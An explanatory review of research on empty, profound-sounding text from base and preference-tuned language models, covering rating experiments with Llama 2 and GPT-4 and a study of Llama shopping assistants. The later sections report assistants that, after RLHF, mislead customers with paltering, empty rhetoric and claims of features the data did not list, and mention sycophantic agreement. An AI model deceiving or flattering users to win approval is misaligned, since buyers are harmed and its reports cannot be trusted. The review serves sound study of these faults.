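# Vacuous profundity in base and preference-tuned language models

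## What vacuous profundity is and what the comparison asks

Vacuous profundity is text that seems deep or significant but, on closer reading, makes no definite claim and gives no insight. Horoscopes and mission statements are full of it, and so are some answers from large language models. For example, a model asked about grief may write several sensible paragraphs and then end with a line that sounds wise but says nothing a reader could agree or disagree with.

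Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of which people wrote. They then train it further, and much of this training pushes it towards answers that raters like. Either phase could cause vacuous profundity. People publish many empty statements that sound profound, so a model that imitates human writing well should produce some too. Raters may also like a resonant last line, in which case training a model to please them would teach it to write one. Measuring vacuous profundity in the same model before and after the further training should help separate these explanations.

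### Sentences built to mean nothing

The standard test comes from psychology. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) studied whether people notice when an impressive sentence is empty. They needed sentences whose emptiness nobody could dispute, so they took ten from two websites that generate text at random. One site shuffles words from the Twitter feed of Deepak Chopra, a best-selling writer on spirituality and health. The other uses a list of profound-sounding words that its maker compiled. A typical result is "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". Psychologists call a grammatical sentence like this, built from impressive abstract words without regard to meaning, a pseudo-profound statement.

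Grammar helps a vacuous sentence seem profound. "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" seems meaningful, but the same six words in scrambled order are plainly nonsense to any reader, because nothing about them suggests that a speaker had a point to make.

Participants rated each sentence from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"), with 3 standing for "fairly profound". The instructions explained that profound means "of deep meaning; of great and broadly inclusive significance". Over four experiments Pennycook and colleagues added real tweets by Chopra, which they had picked for their vagueness, along with popular motivational quotations ("A wet person does not fear the rain") and mundane truths ("Newborn babies require constant attention"). The mean ratings were these:

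| Sentences | 279 students | 187 online participants | 114 online participants | 232 online participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated | 2.6 | 2.46 | 2.72 (pooled with tweets) | 2.29 |
| Chopra's tweets | – | 2.77 | (pooled) | – |
| Motivational quotations | – | – | 3.05 | 3.13 |
| Mundane truths | – | – | 1.44 | – |

People rated random strings of buzzwords as much more profound than true statements about babies. They rated the quotations higher still, by 0.33 points in one experiment and 0.84 in another, so the average reader does notice a difference, but rather unsteadily. *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound*, a later study with the same ten items, reported a mean rating of 2.66.

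The tweets are the most relevant to language models. A person wrote them, readers rated them slightly above random output, and people who rated one set highly tended to rate the other highly too (a correlation of 0.88). Text like this is therefore on the open web, where developers collect training data.

People may rate empty sentences as deep partly because of what they mean by "deep". In *Delving into depth*, Cova, Schöpfer and Bezat (2024) found that people use the word for something that has a meaning, makes them think, helps them understand something better, concerns an important matter and has an emotional impact. A pseudo-profound statement can meet three of these criteria, since it mentions an important matter such as consciousness or infinity, may move readers and may well make them think. It fails on meaning and understanding, the two criteria that take effort to check.

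### Neighbouring faults

A benchmark of factual accuracy would miss a sentence like "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" because it makes no claim definite enough to check. "The heart produces all mental activity" is false, but it is definite enough for a reader to find out that it is wrong.

Vacuity is also different from indifference to truth, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, considered the essence of bullshit. A car dealer who says that a car had one previous owner, without having checked, is bullshitting in this sense, yet the claim is clear and may be true. A sincere mystic may care a great deal about truth and still write sentences with no content. Frankfurt's definition is also hard to apply to a language model because it depends on a state of mind, and whether models have such states is disputed.

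In *Deeper into Bullshit*, Cohen complained that Frankfurt's account worked badly for the academic bullshit that interested him. Cohen looked for the fault in the text, which is unclear and which nobody can make clear. His rough test was to add or remove a "not" and see whether the sentence becomes less plausible. Adding "not" to "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" leaves it sounding just as good, while adding it to "Newborn babies require constant attention" makes it obviously wrong.

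The test requires a competent reader, though. Most people would find a theorem in number theory and its negation equally plausible, even though the theorem is not vacuous. Readers who work through obscure writing often find a definite claim in it, so difficulty alone is poor evidence that a text is vacuous. Cova and colleagues describe the philosopher Bence Nanay's theory that what makes a work profound is that it resists easy interpretation while drawing the reader to keep trying.

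The last related concept is dullness. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) treats low information density as a mark of "slop", the popular name for wordy, generic machine writing. A tedious memo can be slop without sounding deep. One of the paper's measures estimates the density of ideas by dividing the number of verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions by the total number of words. By the raw count, the empty sentence "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" is denser than the sentence about newborn babies, with four qualifying words out of six against three out of five.

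### From base model to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers make a base model by training it on a very large body of text, only to assign high probability to each token given the tokens before it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model therefore treats an instruction as one more text to continue. If the prompt is "Write a sentence about time", the model may continue with nine more writing exercises. Anyone who wants an aphorism or an essay from a base model has to choose a prompt, a format, perhaps some examples, and settings for the random sampling of tokens. These choices, together called the elicitation, can change the results as much as training does.

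Post-training is all the training done after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns by imitation, predicting the tokens of example answers to instructions. These examples are fewer and more deliberate than the text used to train the base model, and in many open datasets another language model wrote them.

Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers to train a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes, annotators rank pairs of answers and developers train a separate reward model to predict the rankings. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well with the reward model, with a penalty that grows as its probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO)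 trains on the pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With either method, a habit that annotators favour only slightly can become frequent.

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks where a program determines the reward by checking a mathematical answer or running code. This reward doesn't depend on raters' taste, so there is no obvious reason for this stage to encourage aphorisms, though it may change a model's prose as a side effect.

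Some developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each training stage, so outsiders can follow the whole sequence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) used such checkpoints to track a different fault, confident errors. One of its sequences goes from the base model Mistral 7B through SFT on conversations to DPO on preferences. In another, the Tülu 3 models, the rate of confident errors was 0.28% in the base model, 1.16% after SFT and 2.79% after DPO. Comparing only the first and last models would have shown a tenfold rise, which could wrongly be attributed entirely to preference training, when SFT, which involves no preferences, had already quadrupled the rate. The same mistake is easy to make about vacuous profundity when a study compares only a base model and a finished assistant.

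### Three hypotheses

In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) had models rate pseudo-profound statements and asked why the ratings were so high. They named two possible causes, the training data and the later tuning. Either could also explain why models write such sentences, and the two may act together.

According to the imitation hypothesis, language models learn to write empty profundities from human text in pretraining, and write them in the genres where people do. If so, a base model given the opening of a sermon or a wellness blog should produce them at about the human rate, and post-training should leave that rate roughly unchanged. Two models with different pretraining data should also differ more in this rate than two with the same pretraining but different tuning.

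According to the creation hypothesis, post-training creates the habit of writing vacuous profundity. If so, a base model would write almost none, even when the prompt invites it, and the habit would first appear at an identifiable stage of post-training. Tuning a different base model on the same data should also produce the habit.

The amplification hypothesis is that post-training selects and strengthens a habit the model acquired in pretraining. If so, a base model should produce vacuous profundity at a modest rate and in contexts that suit it. After post-training, the same model should produce it far more often, including where it doesn't fit, such as at the end of an email about parking. The phrases the tuned model uses most should already occur in the base model's output. Because the effect depends on what the tuning rewards, some developers' tuning might lower the rate.

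Studies of other habits make it plausible that tuning amplifies vacuous profundity, but they don't settle the question. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for the components that lead a model to agree with a mistaken user. The base model already had these components, but the ten strongest in the earlier part of the tuned model had more than twice the effect there that they had in the base model. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) planted traits in models, including a blissful manner, and then trained the models over repeated cycles. The traits often grew stronger under DPO but rarely under SFT, so the kind of post-training probably matters.

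*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested the idea that models learn to use em dashes in pretraining and that RLHF makes them use more. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in about 8,200 words and the tuned version wrote none in about 9,200, while one of OpenAI's tuned models wrote 14 per thousand words. Four dashes are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the test included no base version of OpenAI's model. Still, the Llama result is a reason not to assume that tuning always strengthens a habit.

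Two problems make the hypotheses hard to tell apart. The first is that creation and amplification look alike when the base model rarely writes vacuous sentences. Finding none in 300 samples rules out, at the usual 95% level, only rates above about 1%. A habit that appears once in 500 answers could easily be missed, yet preference tuning could still amplify it. The second problem is contamination. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that recent base models, including Llama and Mistral, may have been trained on other models' output, and prefers OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively clean. A new base model that writes like a chatbot may have learned the style from text written by an earlier model that had been through post-training.

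### Why variety is a different quantity

Much of the research on base and tuned models concerns output diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. Tuned models often show mode collapse, where their answers concentrate on a few typical ones. Mode collapse is evidence of repetition rather than emptiness, though the two are easy to confuse because both are familiar faults of chatbot writing.

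Answers can be varied and still all be vacuous. Suppose two models each answer the question "What is patience?" a hundred times. The first writes a hundred different lines like "Patience is the doorway through which time remembers itself" and "Patience is where stillness becomes direction". The second writes "Patience is putting up with a delay without getting angry" every time. The first model gives 100 distinct answers and the second gives 1, but the share of vacuous answers is 100% for the first and 0% for the second. Similarly, the websites that supplied Pennycook and colleagues with their sentences generate text at random, so their output hardly ever repeats but is always vacuous.

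A fall in diversity also doesn't predict whether vacuity will rise or fall. Suppose a base model gives 70 plain answers and 30 vacuous ones, and after tuning it gives the same answer all 100 times. The vacuous share becomes either zero or 100%, depending on whether that answer is plain or vacuous.

A model's problem-solving ability narrows in a similar way. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) followed models through SFT and then reinforcement learning on school mathematics. During reinforcement learning, the chance of a correct answer on a single try kept rising, while the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 tries fell. The models became more reliable but less varied in their answers, which most users would consider an improvement on that task.

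### What researchers have counted so far

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that counts pseudo-profound sentences in the output of matched base and tuned models. The available studies mostly measure how profound a model rates other people's sentences, how original or varied its writing is, or which words and constructions it tends to use. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which turns Frankfurt's definition of bullshit into a metric, treats pseudo-profound text as "empty rhetoric". *SlopBench* (2026) ranks 18 models on nearly 20,000 pieces of writing by counting repeated and inflated surface patterns, but it does not measure truth or coherence.

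Thomas (2026), in *Mapping 'Profundity' in LLMs*, tested the base and tuned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 200 literary and philosophical quotations, 200 pseudo-profound sentences from a template generator and 200 mundane observations. For the base model, Thomas used the internal vectors, the lists of numbers by which the network represents each sentence, and a simple classifier sorted them into the three groups with 98% accuracy. The tuned model instead rated the similarity of pairs of sentences from 0 to 100. In a map drawn from those ratings, the quotations and the pseudo-profound sentences overlapped more than in the base model's map. Thomas suggests that tuning may weaken the distinction, but the difference could just as well come from using different tests for the two models. The classifier may also have learned to spot the template, and Thomas acknowledges that style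 could explain some of the separation. The experiment also concerns only how models recognize such sentences, and a model that recognizes them well might still write them.

The closest work to the missing count is a study of Mandarin. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines the construction *bushi X, ershi Y*, "not X, but Y", whose English counterpart is a notorious mark of chatbot prose. The construction can make a sentence seem insightful by rejecting a view that nobody held. In one of the paper's examples, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title says the point was not that he finally won but that he earned redemption over twenty-odd years, although no one had suggested otherwise.

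They gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 checkpoints from five families of open models and counted the construction. Its frequency rose from base to SFT in all five families, and rose again from SFT to DPO in the two families that had a DPO checkpoint. Either creation or amplification would produce such rises, but these are tiny. The largest was 0.165 uses per 10,000 characters, or about one extra use per 60,000 characters. In one family, the frequency falls from base to SFT if answers that hit the length limit are excluded, and in another, much of the frequency comes from concentrated repetition. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used the construction less than the human writers in the comparison did. Five commercial models used it at 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate, but the study has no base versions of those models.

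Peng and colleagues also judged whether each use was needed. Of 307 uses, all from the commercial models, 74 rejected something that the context gave no reason to bring up, and another 86 repeated a correction that the text had already made or otherwise added nothing. These judgments are a much closer measure of vacuity than a count of the form.

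## Llama 2 with and without RLHF as a judge of profound-sounding sentences

In 2023, Herrera-Berg and colleagues gave six language models the rating task that Pennycook and colleagues had designed for people. Two of the models were 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with RLHF and one without. The version with RLHF rated every sentence as more profound than the other version did, which Herrera-Berg and colleagues considered "a hint" that RLHF makes models credulous. Later writers have built on this result.

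### Six models and 50 sentences

The main test set had 30 pseudo-profound statements, ten mundane ones and ten motivational quotations. Twenty of the pseudo-profound statements came from the two random generators and ten were Chopra's tweets. Herrera-Berg and colleagues also prepared 60 new pseudo-profound statements, taking half from the same sources and making the other half by swapping nouns in the old ones for related words. The models rated old and new statements similarly, so the results probably don't depend on the published statements having been in the training data.

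The other four models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Flan-T5 XL, Vicuna 13B and Tk-Instruct 11B. The experiment used ten prompts and two temperatures, with 20 repetitions. (The temperature sets how random the sampling of tokens is, and it made no significant difference here.)

People gave the pseudo-profound statements a mean rating of 2.56 out of 5, while GPT-4 gave them 3.70. Like people, GPT-4 rated mundane statements lowest and quotations highest. It rated all three kinds of sentence higher than people did, by amounts that did not differ significantly, so there is no clear sign that it overrated pseudo-profound statements more than mundane ones. Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the pseudo-profound statements, and both versions of Llama 2 overrated those the most. Tk-Instruct, by contrast, underrated even the quotations.

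Two prompts lowered GPT-4's ratings of pseudo-profound statements to the human level without changing its ratings of the other sentences. One prompt gave one example of such a statement and the other gave three, and both explained that these statements are not profound because their words make no sense together. The examples helped the other models much less. Since GPT-4 could recognize these statements once the prompt described them, it must already have had some ability to tell them from quotations. Knowing the genre seems to help people too. In one experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, participants who knew who Chopra was rated the random sentences 2.3 on average, compared with 2.6 for the other participants.

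The remaining seven prompts used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps before it answers. They made no difference, but this is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps, because the models had to reply with a single token, the rating, and could not write out any steps. Two of the seven prompts also gave a test item, "The creative adult is the child who survived", as an example of a sentence that deserves a high rating. The supplement to *Bullshit Makes the Art Grow Profounder*, by Turpin, Walker and colleagues, lists that sentence among the ten quotations.

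### Where the scale puts the line

On this scale, only 1 means that a sentence is not profound at all, and 2 means "somewhat profound". Herrera-Berg and colleagues nevertheless treated any rating below 3 as a judgment that the sentence is not profound. By that standard, people recognized that the pseudo-profound statements were not profound, and GPT-4 didn't. The human mean was 2.56, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. Pennycook and colleagues got a nearly identical mean from their students but concluded that the students had mostly failed to notice that the statements were empty. Only 18% of those students had an average rating below 2.

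A threshold of 3 also works poorly for the motivational quotations, which are the experiment's examples of depth, because people's mean ratings of them were only just above 3. GPT-4 rated the pseudo-profound statements 1.14 points higher than people did. This is a large gap on a five-point scale, but it is a difference of degree, since both GPT-4 and people rated random text as having some depth.

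### Does the difference come from RLHF?

Meta published Llama 2 as a base model and as a chat model. The chat model went through SFT and then RLHF, and Meta did not publish the checkpoint in between. The comparison "with and without RLHF" is therefore also a comparison with and without SFT, which could account for some or all of the higher ratings, as it did for part of the rise in confident errors in Tülu 3.

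The study also compares only one pair of models. Fifty sentences and 20 repetitions can establish that these two models differ, but not whether another developer's RLHF, or even a second run of Meta's, would have the same effect.

The base model already rated the sentences much higher than people did. Herrera-Berg and colleagues measured the difference between each model's ratings and people's with generalized eta squared, an effect size that runs from 0 to 1, and found 0.69 for the base model and 0.80 for the chat model. Taken at face value, this counts against the creation hypothesis as an account of how models judge sentences, because the model strongly tended to overrate them before any post-training.

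However, a base model's ratings are hard to interpret. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, points out that a base model's token probabilities reflect which sentences are grammatical, yet base models seem unable to judge grammar explicitly. Ratings of profundity may have a similar problem. A base model given the rating task continues a text that looks like a questionnaire, so the digit it produces may depend on which digits are common in questionnaires as well as on the sentence being rated.

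Flan-T5 and Tk-Instruct provide a little more evidence, since both are Google T5 models that were instruction-tuned without RLHF. Flan-T5's ratings were close to the human ones overall and Tk-Instruct's were lower, so instruction tuning evidently doesn't have to raise ratings. Herrera-Berg and colleagues suggest that Tk-Instruct became overly cautious because some of its more than 1,600 training tasks involved detecting common sense. That may be right, but the two models also differ in size.

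### Higher ratings or poorer discrimination

A tuned model could rate every sentence higher for two reasons. It might have what psychologists call a response bias, using the upper part of the scale for everything, or it might have lost some sensitivity, the ability to tell empty sentences from meaningful ones. Pennycook and colleagues measured sensitivity by subtracting a person's mean rating for pseudo-profound statements from their mean rating for quotations. They also found response bias. In one experiment, 22 of 114 participants gave unusually high ratings to mundane statements, and the same 22 rated the pseudo-profound statements higher than the other participants did.

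Suppose a base model and two tuned versions of it, A and B, each rate three pseudo-profound statements and three quotations:

| Model | Pseudo-profound statements | Quotations | Difference in means | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 4 | 1.33 | 94% |
| Tuned version A | 3, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 5 | 1.33 | 94% |
| Tuned version B | 4, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 5 | 0.33 | 67% |

The last column shows how often the quotation gets the higher rating across all nine pairings of a pseudo-profound statement with a quotation, counting a tie as half. Version A adds one point to every rating and separates the quotations from the nonsense exactly as well as the base model. Version B adds two points to the nonsense and one to the quotations, and separates them much less well. All six ratings go up in both versions, so the finding that Llama 2 with RLHF rated every sentence higher is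 consistent with both.

The published statistics slightly favor A. Herrera-Berg and colleagues tested whether each model's excess over human ratings depended on the kind of sentence. It did for both versions of Llama 2, with an F statistic of 10.42 for the base model and 5.76 for the chat model. If post-training had mainly inflated the ratings of nonsense, which the base model already overrated the most, this dependence should have grown. But an F statistic also depends on how noisy the ratings are, and none of these tests compares the two versions directly. The five-point scale also complicates the comparison, because a model that already gives many 5s cannot rate the best sentences any higher.

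When language models fill in questionnaires, a tendency to choose high or low numbers can affect their answers more than the content of the items does. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 instruction-tuned models. An anxious person agrees with the item "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", whereas a respondent who tends to choose high numbers agrees with both. On the personality questionnaire, the tendency to choose high or low numbers accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every item. Some models tended towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so the tendency doesn't look like a simple product of post-training, but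 Meyer and colleagues tested no base models.

Their method would work for profundity too. They treat an answer as

x = m ± (θ − m) + b + noise,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's position on whatever the items measure, and b is the leaning towards high or low numbers. The sign is plus for ordinary items and minus for reversed ones. Half the difference between the two kinds of answer, added to m, then gives θ, and their average minus m gives b. So one could ask a model how profound a sentence is and, in a separate prompt, how empty it is. A model that answers 4 both times has θ = 3 and b = 1, which means that its apparent enthusiasm is all scale use. If it answers 4 and then 2, θ is 4 and b is 0. One would still have to compare θ for nonsense with θ for quotations, because a model might rate everything as deep however the question is put.

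Closeness to human ratings is not a good measure of how well a model judges pseudo-profound statements, because people judge them poorly. A perfect sceptic who gave all 30 statements a 1 would be 1.56 points from the human mean, further than GPT-4 was. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected the responses of 208,021 people in psychology experiments and tested how well the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted them. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, so it would not be surprising if a chat version of Llama 2 were further from people than its base model is. The average effect of instruction tuning was small (a Cohen's d of 0.11), and the effect of post-training was largest in reasoning and the psychology of language.

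### Looking inside Llama 3

Examining a model's internal vectors avoids the trouble with ratings. Thomas did this for the base version of Llama 3 8B in a student report, produced during a summer scholarship at the University of Newcastle in Australia.

The classifier that sorted quotations, pseudo-profound sentences and mundane remarks with 98% accuracy may have relied on fairly shallow clues. When Thomas reduced the vectors to three dimensions, the main axis had a correlation of 0.66 with concreteness, the degree to which words refer to things one can see or touch. On a five-point concreteness scale, the quotations averaged 2.47, the pseudo-profound sentences 2.41 and the mundane remarks 3.04. This axis separates lofty language from plain language but is nearly useless for separating deep sentences from empty ones. However, the classifier had access to the full vectors, so it could also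 have used the templates behind the pseudo-profound sentences, or word frequency, since the quotations contained more common words.

The evidence for the tuned version is much weaker. Thomas did not run the classifier on it, so there is no figure to compare with the base model's 98%, and neither version had to rate how profound the sentences were. The categories overlap more on the map drawn from the tuned model's similarity ratings, but that map covers only 180 of the 600 sentences. It also fits its data less well, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between the original distances and those on the map, against 0.87 for the base model. The poorer fit could by itself blur the categories. In a blog post for AMSI, the Australian mathematics institute that sponsored the project, Thomas wrote that the categories became harder to separate after fine-tuning. The report is rightly more cautious. Meta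 publishes both versions of Llama 3, so a fair test would extract the same vectors from each and run the same classifier on them.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the rating experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now several generations old. Results on related abilities are mixed. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* describes BullshitBench, which tests whether models object to nonsensical questions. Until the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted such questions at least half the time. Late that year, Anthropic's Claude models began to object more than 70% of the time. But AFP's *ChatGPT gives high rank to meaningless sentences, sparking academic concern* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT models often rated pseudo-literary nonsense as good writing, even with their reasoning switched on.

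### Rating sentences and writing them

Even if RLHF made Llama 2 a worse judge of empty sentences, it wouldn't follow that RLHF made it write more of them. A model only has to produce a number to rate a sentence, but to write one it has to assign those words a higher probability than the alternatives, in response to a prompt that may be about something unrelated. A model could rate "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" a 4 and never write anything like it, or rate it a 1 and still end a condolence letter with an equally empty line, because condolence letters often end that way.

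A model can rate a sentence as making little sense and still write a context in which it makes sense. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, took 40 strange sentences from each of five datasets and had people and two small instruction-tuned models rate how much sense they made, from 1 to 7. The models gave lower ratings than the people did. But contexts written by the same models raised the average human rating from about 3.9 to between 5.3 and 5.4. For instance, both human raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" a 1 until they read a model's description of lightning that made the figures in a portrait seem to run.

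The harshness contrasts with the profundity experiment, in which most of the models were too generous. The models, sentences and question were all different, and a model might well rate the same sentence as both deep and senseless.

Asking models to write nonsense would be a poor way to measure how often they produce it in ordinary answers. In informal tests, Lupyan found that base models could write implausible sentences such as "A cat barks at the dog" but struggled to write meaningless ones. They gained this ability after fine-tuning on a small set of instructions. A tuned model may just be better at following the prompt, which has little to do with how often it writes vacuous text unprompted.

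When developers use a language model to score answers during preference tuning, its judgments should predict what the tuned model writes, because the scores become the reward. Preference tuning depends on which answer scores higher, so a lenient judge that adds a point to every score does no harm. The harm comes from a judge that can't reliably tell profound sentences from empty ones. With version A from the table as the judge, no pseudo-profound statement outscores a quotation, although one ties. With version B, one pseudo-profound statement gets a 5 and beats a quotation with a 4, so a model in training would learn to prefer the empty sentence.

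## Empty rhetoric in shopping assistants before and after RLHF

*Machine Bullshit*, a study by researchers at Princeton and Berkeley, tested RLHF with rewards based on another language model's preferences. Two Llama models acting as shopping assistants produced "empty rhetoric" more often after a round of RLHF than before. The study comes closer to counting vacuous text than the rating experiments do, because it examines what models write. However, the models "before RLHF" had probably already been through post-training, and people hardly agree on which replies are empty.

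### How the assistants learned to please customers

The assistants came from an earlier experiment in a simulated shop, described in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. The customer can't see their features, but the assistant has a table of them with some entries missing. After talking to the assistant, the customer buys a television or leaves.

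To collect preferences, Liang and colleagues had the customer talk to the assistants of two shops and choose the more satisfactory service. The customer chose before finding out whether the television had 8K resolution, so an assistant could be chosen for raising false hopes. They trained each assistant, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on 10,000 of these comparisons, using a reward model for some versions and DPO for others. *Machine Bullshit* doesn't specify which versions they tested.

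The customer was also a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, so no human preferences went into this "RLHF". Liang and colleagues compared the model's choices with people's in ten scenarios, with 30 participants each, and the majority picked the same shop as the model every time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be as low as about 74% at the usual 95% confidence level.

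The Llama 2 assistant trained with a reward model reached an average customer satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' average utility was −0.71. Utility was −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and above 0 for buying a suitable product, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought a product without the required feature.

### The rise in empty rhetoric

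*Machine Bullshit* defines empty rhetoric as fluent, superficially persuasive text that "lacks substantive content" and offers "no actionable or factual insight". One of its examples is "This red car combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone." An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, checked each reply for empty rhetoric and three other faults: paltering (true statements that mislead), weasel words (such as "experts believe") and unverified claims.

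The judge read replies from three test sets. Marketplace consists of 1,200 scenarios in the simulated shop. BullshitEval has 2,400 scenarios in which the model plays one of 100 assistants, such as a car salesperson or a financial adviser. The third set asks about political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories. All four faults became more common after RLHF on every set:

| Test set | Empty rhetoric | Paltering | Weasel words | Unverified claims |
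|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | +39.8 | +57.8 | +26.8 | +55.6 |
| BullshitEval (figures in the text) | +9.4 | +7.9 | +9.9 | +9.4 |
| BullshitEval (figures in the chart) | +7.7 | +7.4 | +9.3 | +7.7 |
| Political questions | +6.1 | +4.1 | +9.8 | +4.2 |

The paper gives these changes as percentages, but they are probably percentage points, since the charts show shares of replies. If so, about four more in every ten shopping-assistant replies contained empty rhetoric, whereas a relative rise of 39.8% could mean a change from 10% to 14%. This ambiguity can't explain why BullshitEval has two sets of figures. If a rise of 9.3 points in weasel words were also a relative rise of 9.9%, their share would have gone from 94% to 103%, which is impossible. One of the two sets is presumably a mistake.

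In one shopping example, a customer needs a television with an OLED panel. Before RLHF, Llama 2 replies that two of the listings don't specify the panel type and that the third television has a different kind. After RLHF, it replies that the first two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which promotes the televisions instead of addressing whether they have OLED panels. The claim isn't quite vacuous, though, because a buyer could check how black the screen gets.

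Empty rhetoric rose four or five times as much in shopping conversations as on BullshitEval, probably because the reward came only from shopping conversations. A shopping assistant often lacks the fact that the customer wants, and enthusiasm about something else pleases the customer more than "not specified" does. Political questions, such as those about human rights, rarely put the model in that position. BullshitEval is closer to shopping because many of its prompts involve selling something, and its rise falls between the other two. Starting rates may also have mattered, since if many BullshitEval replies already contained empty rhetoric before RLHF, there were fewer replies that RLHF could add it to.

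Commercial developers collect preferences on a much wider range of requests, so a habit their raters reward could appear in more places, though the shop experiment doesn't test this.

### Indifference to truth

*Machine Bullshit* also introduces the Bullshit Index, which measures how far a model's claims depend on what it "believes". To estimate the belief, the researchers asked the model a separate multiple-choice question, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and recorded the probability p that it gave to "yes". They then recorded whether it told the customer yes (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The index is

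BI = 1 − |r|, with r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average p for products with y = 1 and y = 0, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of products with y = 1. The quantity r is an ordinary correlation between p and y.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of two televisions having 8K resolution and 0.1 to each of two others. If it claims 8K for only the two likely ones, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims 8K for three of the four, r falls to 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. If it claims 8K for one likely and one unlikely television, the claims are uncorrelated with the probabilities and the index is 1. If it claims 8K for only the two unlikely ones, r is −1 but the index is again 0, because the index ignores the sign of r.

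In the shopping task, the index rose from 0.379 before RLHF to 0.665 after it. The size of the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims therefore fell from 0.62 to 0.34, and its beliefs could account for only 11% of the variation in its claims, down from 39%. When the table left a feature blank, Llama 3 told the customer in 84.5% of cases that the product had that feature, up from 20.9% before RLHF.

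These claims are definite, and most are false or unsupported. The index excludes a sentence about a car's charm and adventure because the sentence makes no claim to compare with a belief. A rise in the index is therefore not evidence of more vacuous text.

The effects of prompting also suggest that the two measures are separate. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering raised its rate of empty rhetoric on BullshitEval by 20.9 points, while its index rose only from 0.952 to 0.955, though an index so close to 1 had little room to rise. Chain-of-thought prompting increased empty rhetoric in all six models that *Machine Bullshit* tested this way, mostly by 4 to 14 points. Telling GPT-4o-mini to serve a company's interests as well as the user's raised its rate by 16 points. Prompts alone can thus change the rate by more than RLHF did on the same benchmark, although the models were different.

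### What empty rhetoric costs a buyer

To estimate how much each fault hurt customers, *Machine Bullshit* used a regression that held the other three constant. Paltering lowered a customer's utility by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 after. Empty rhetoric did no significant harm either time, and its estimated effects were slightly positive, at 0.11 and 0.08. A likely reason is that praise for a television's charm gives a customer no false information to act on.

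This result raises a problem for hindsight simulation, the remedy that the project website for *Machine Bullshit* proposes and that gives *RLHS* its name. In this method, the simulated customer finds out whether the product has the required feature before judging the service. The method did reduce deception. In a study with 200 people, the regret rate was 64% with the ordinary RLHF assistant and 23% with the one trained on hindsight.

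But customers who look back on a purchase have little reason to mark down empty rhetoric that did them no harm, so feedback given in hindsight may leave much of it in place. Neither paper measured this. The same problem would arise with a letter of advice that ends on a resonant but empty line, which readers could ignore without harm.

### Which model came before RLHF

The two papers don't fully identify the starting models. *Machine Bullshit* calls them base models, and *RLHS* names them only as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Meta uses these names for its base models and adds "chat" or "Instruct" for the post-trained versions, so the names suggest that the starting models had no post-training.

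The assistants' behavior suggests that they were not base models before RLHF. In the published examples from that stage, they open with "I'd be happy to help you with that", answer the question and offer further help. A base model could imitate this if the prompt set up a conversation. But the starting version of Llama 3 also refused 62% of the time when a privacy test asked for people's email addresses, which is harder to explain because developers usually teach models to refuse such requests in post-training. Liang and colleagues may have started from Meta's chat versions or done some supervised fine-tuning (SFT) themselves. *RLHS* describes SFT as the usual initial stage but doesn't report carrying it out.

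If the starting models were Meta's chat versions, Llama 2 had already been through RLHF, and the experiment compares it before and after more RLHF. In either case, the experiment isolates the effect of one added round of training with one narrow reward. It is therefore better evidence about preference tuning than a comparison of Llama 2's base and chat versions, which also differ in SFT. It provides little evidence about pretraining.

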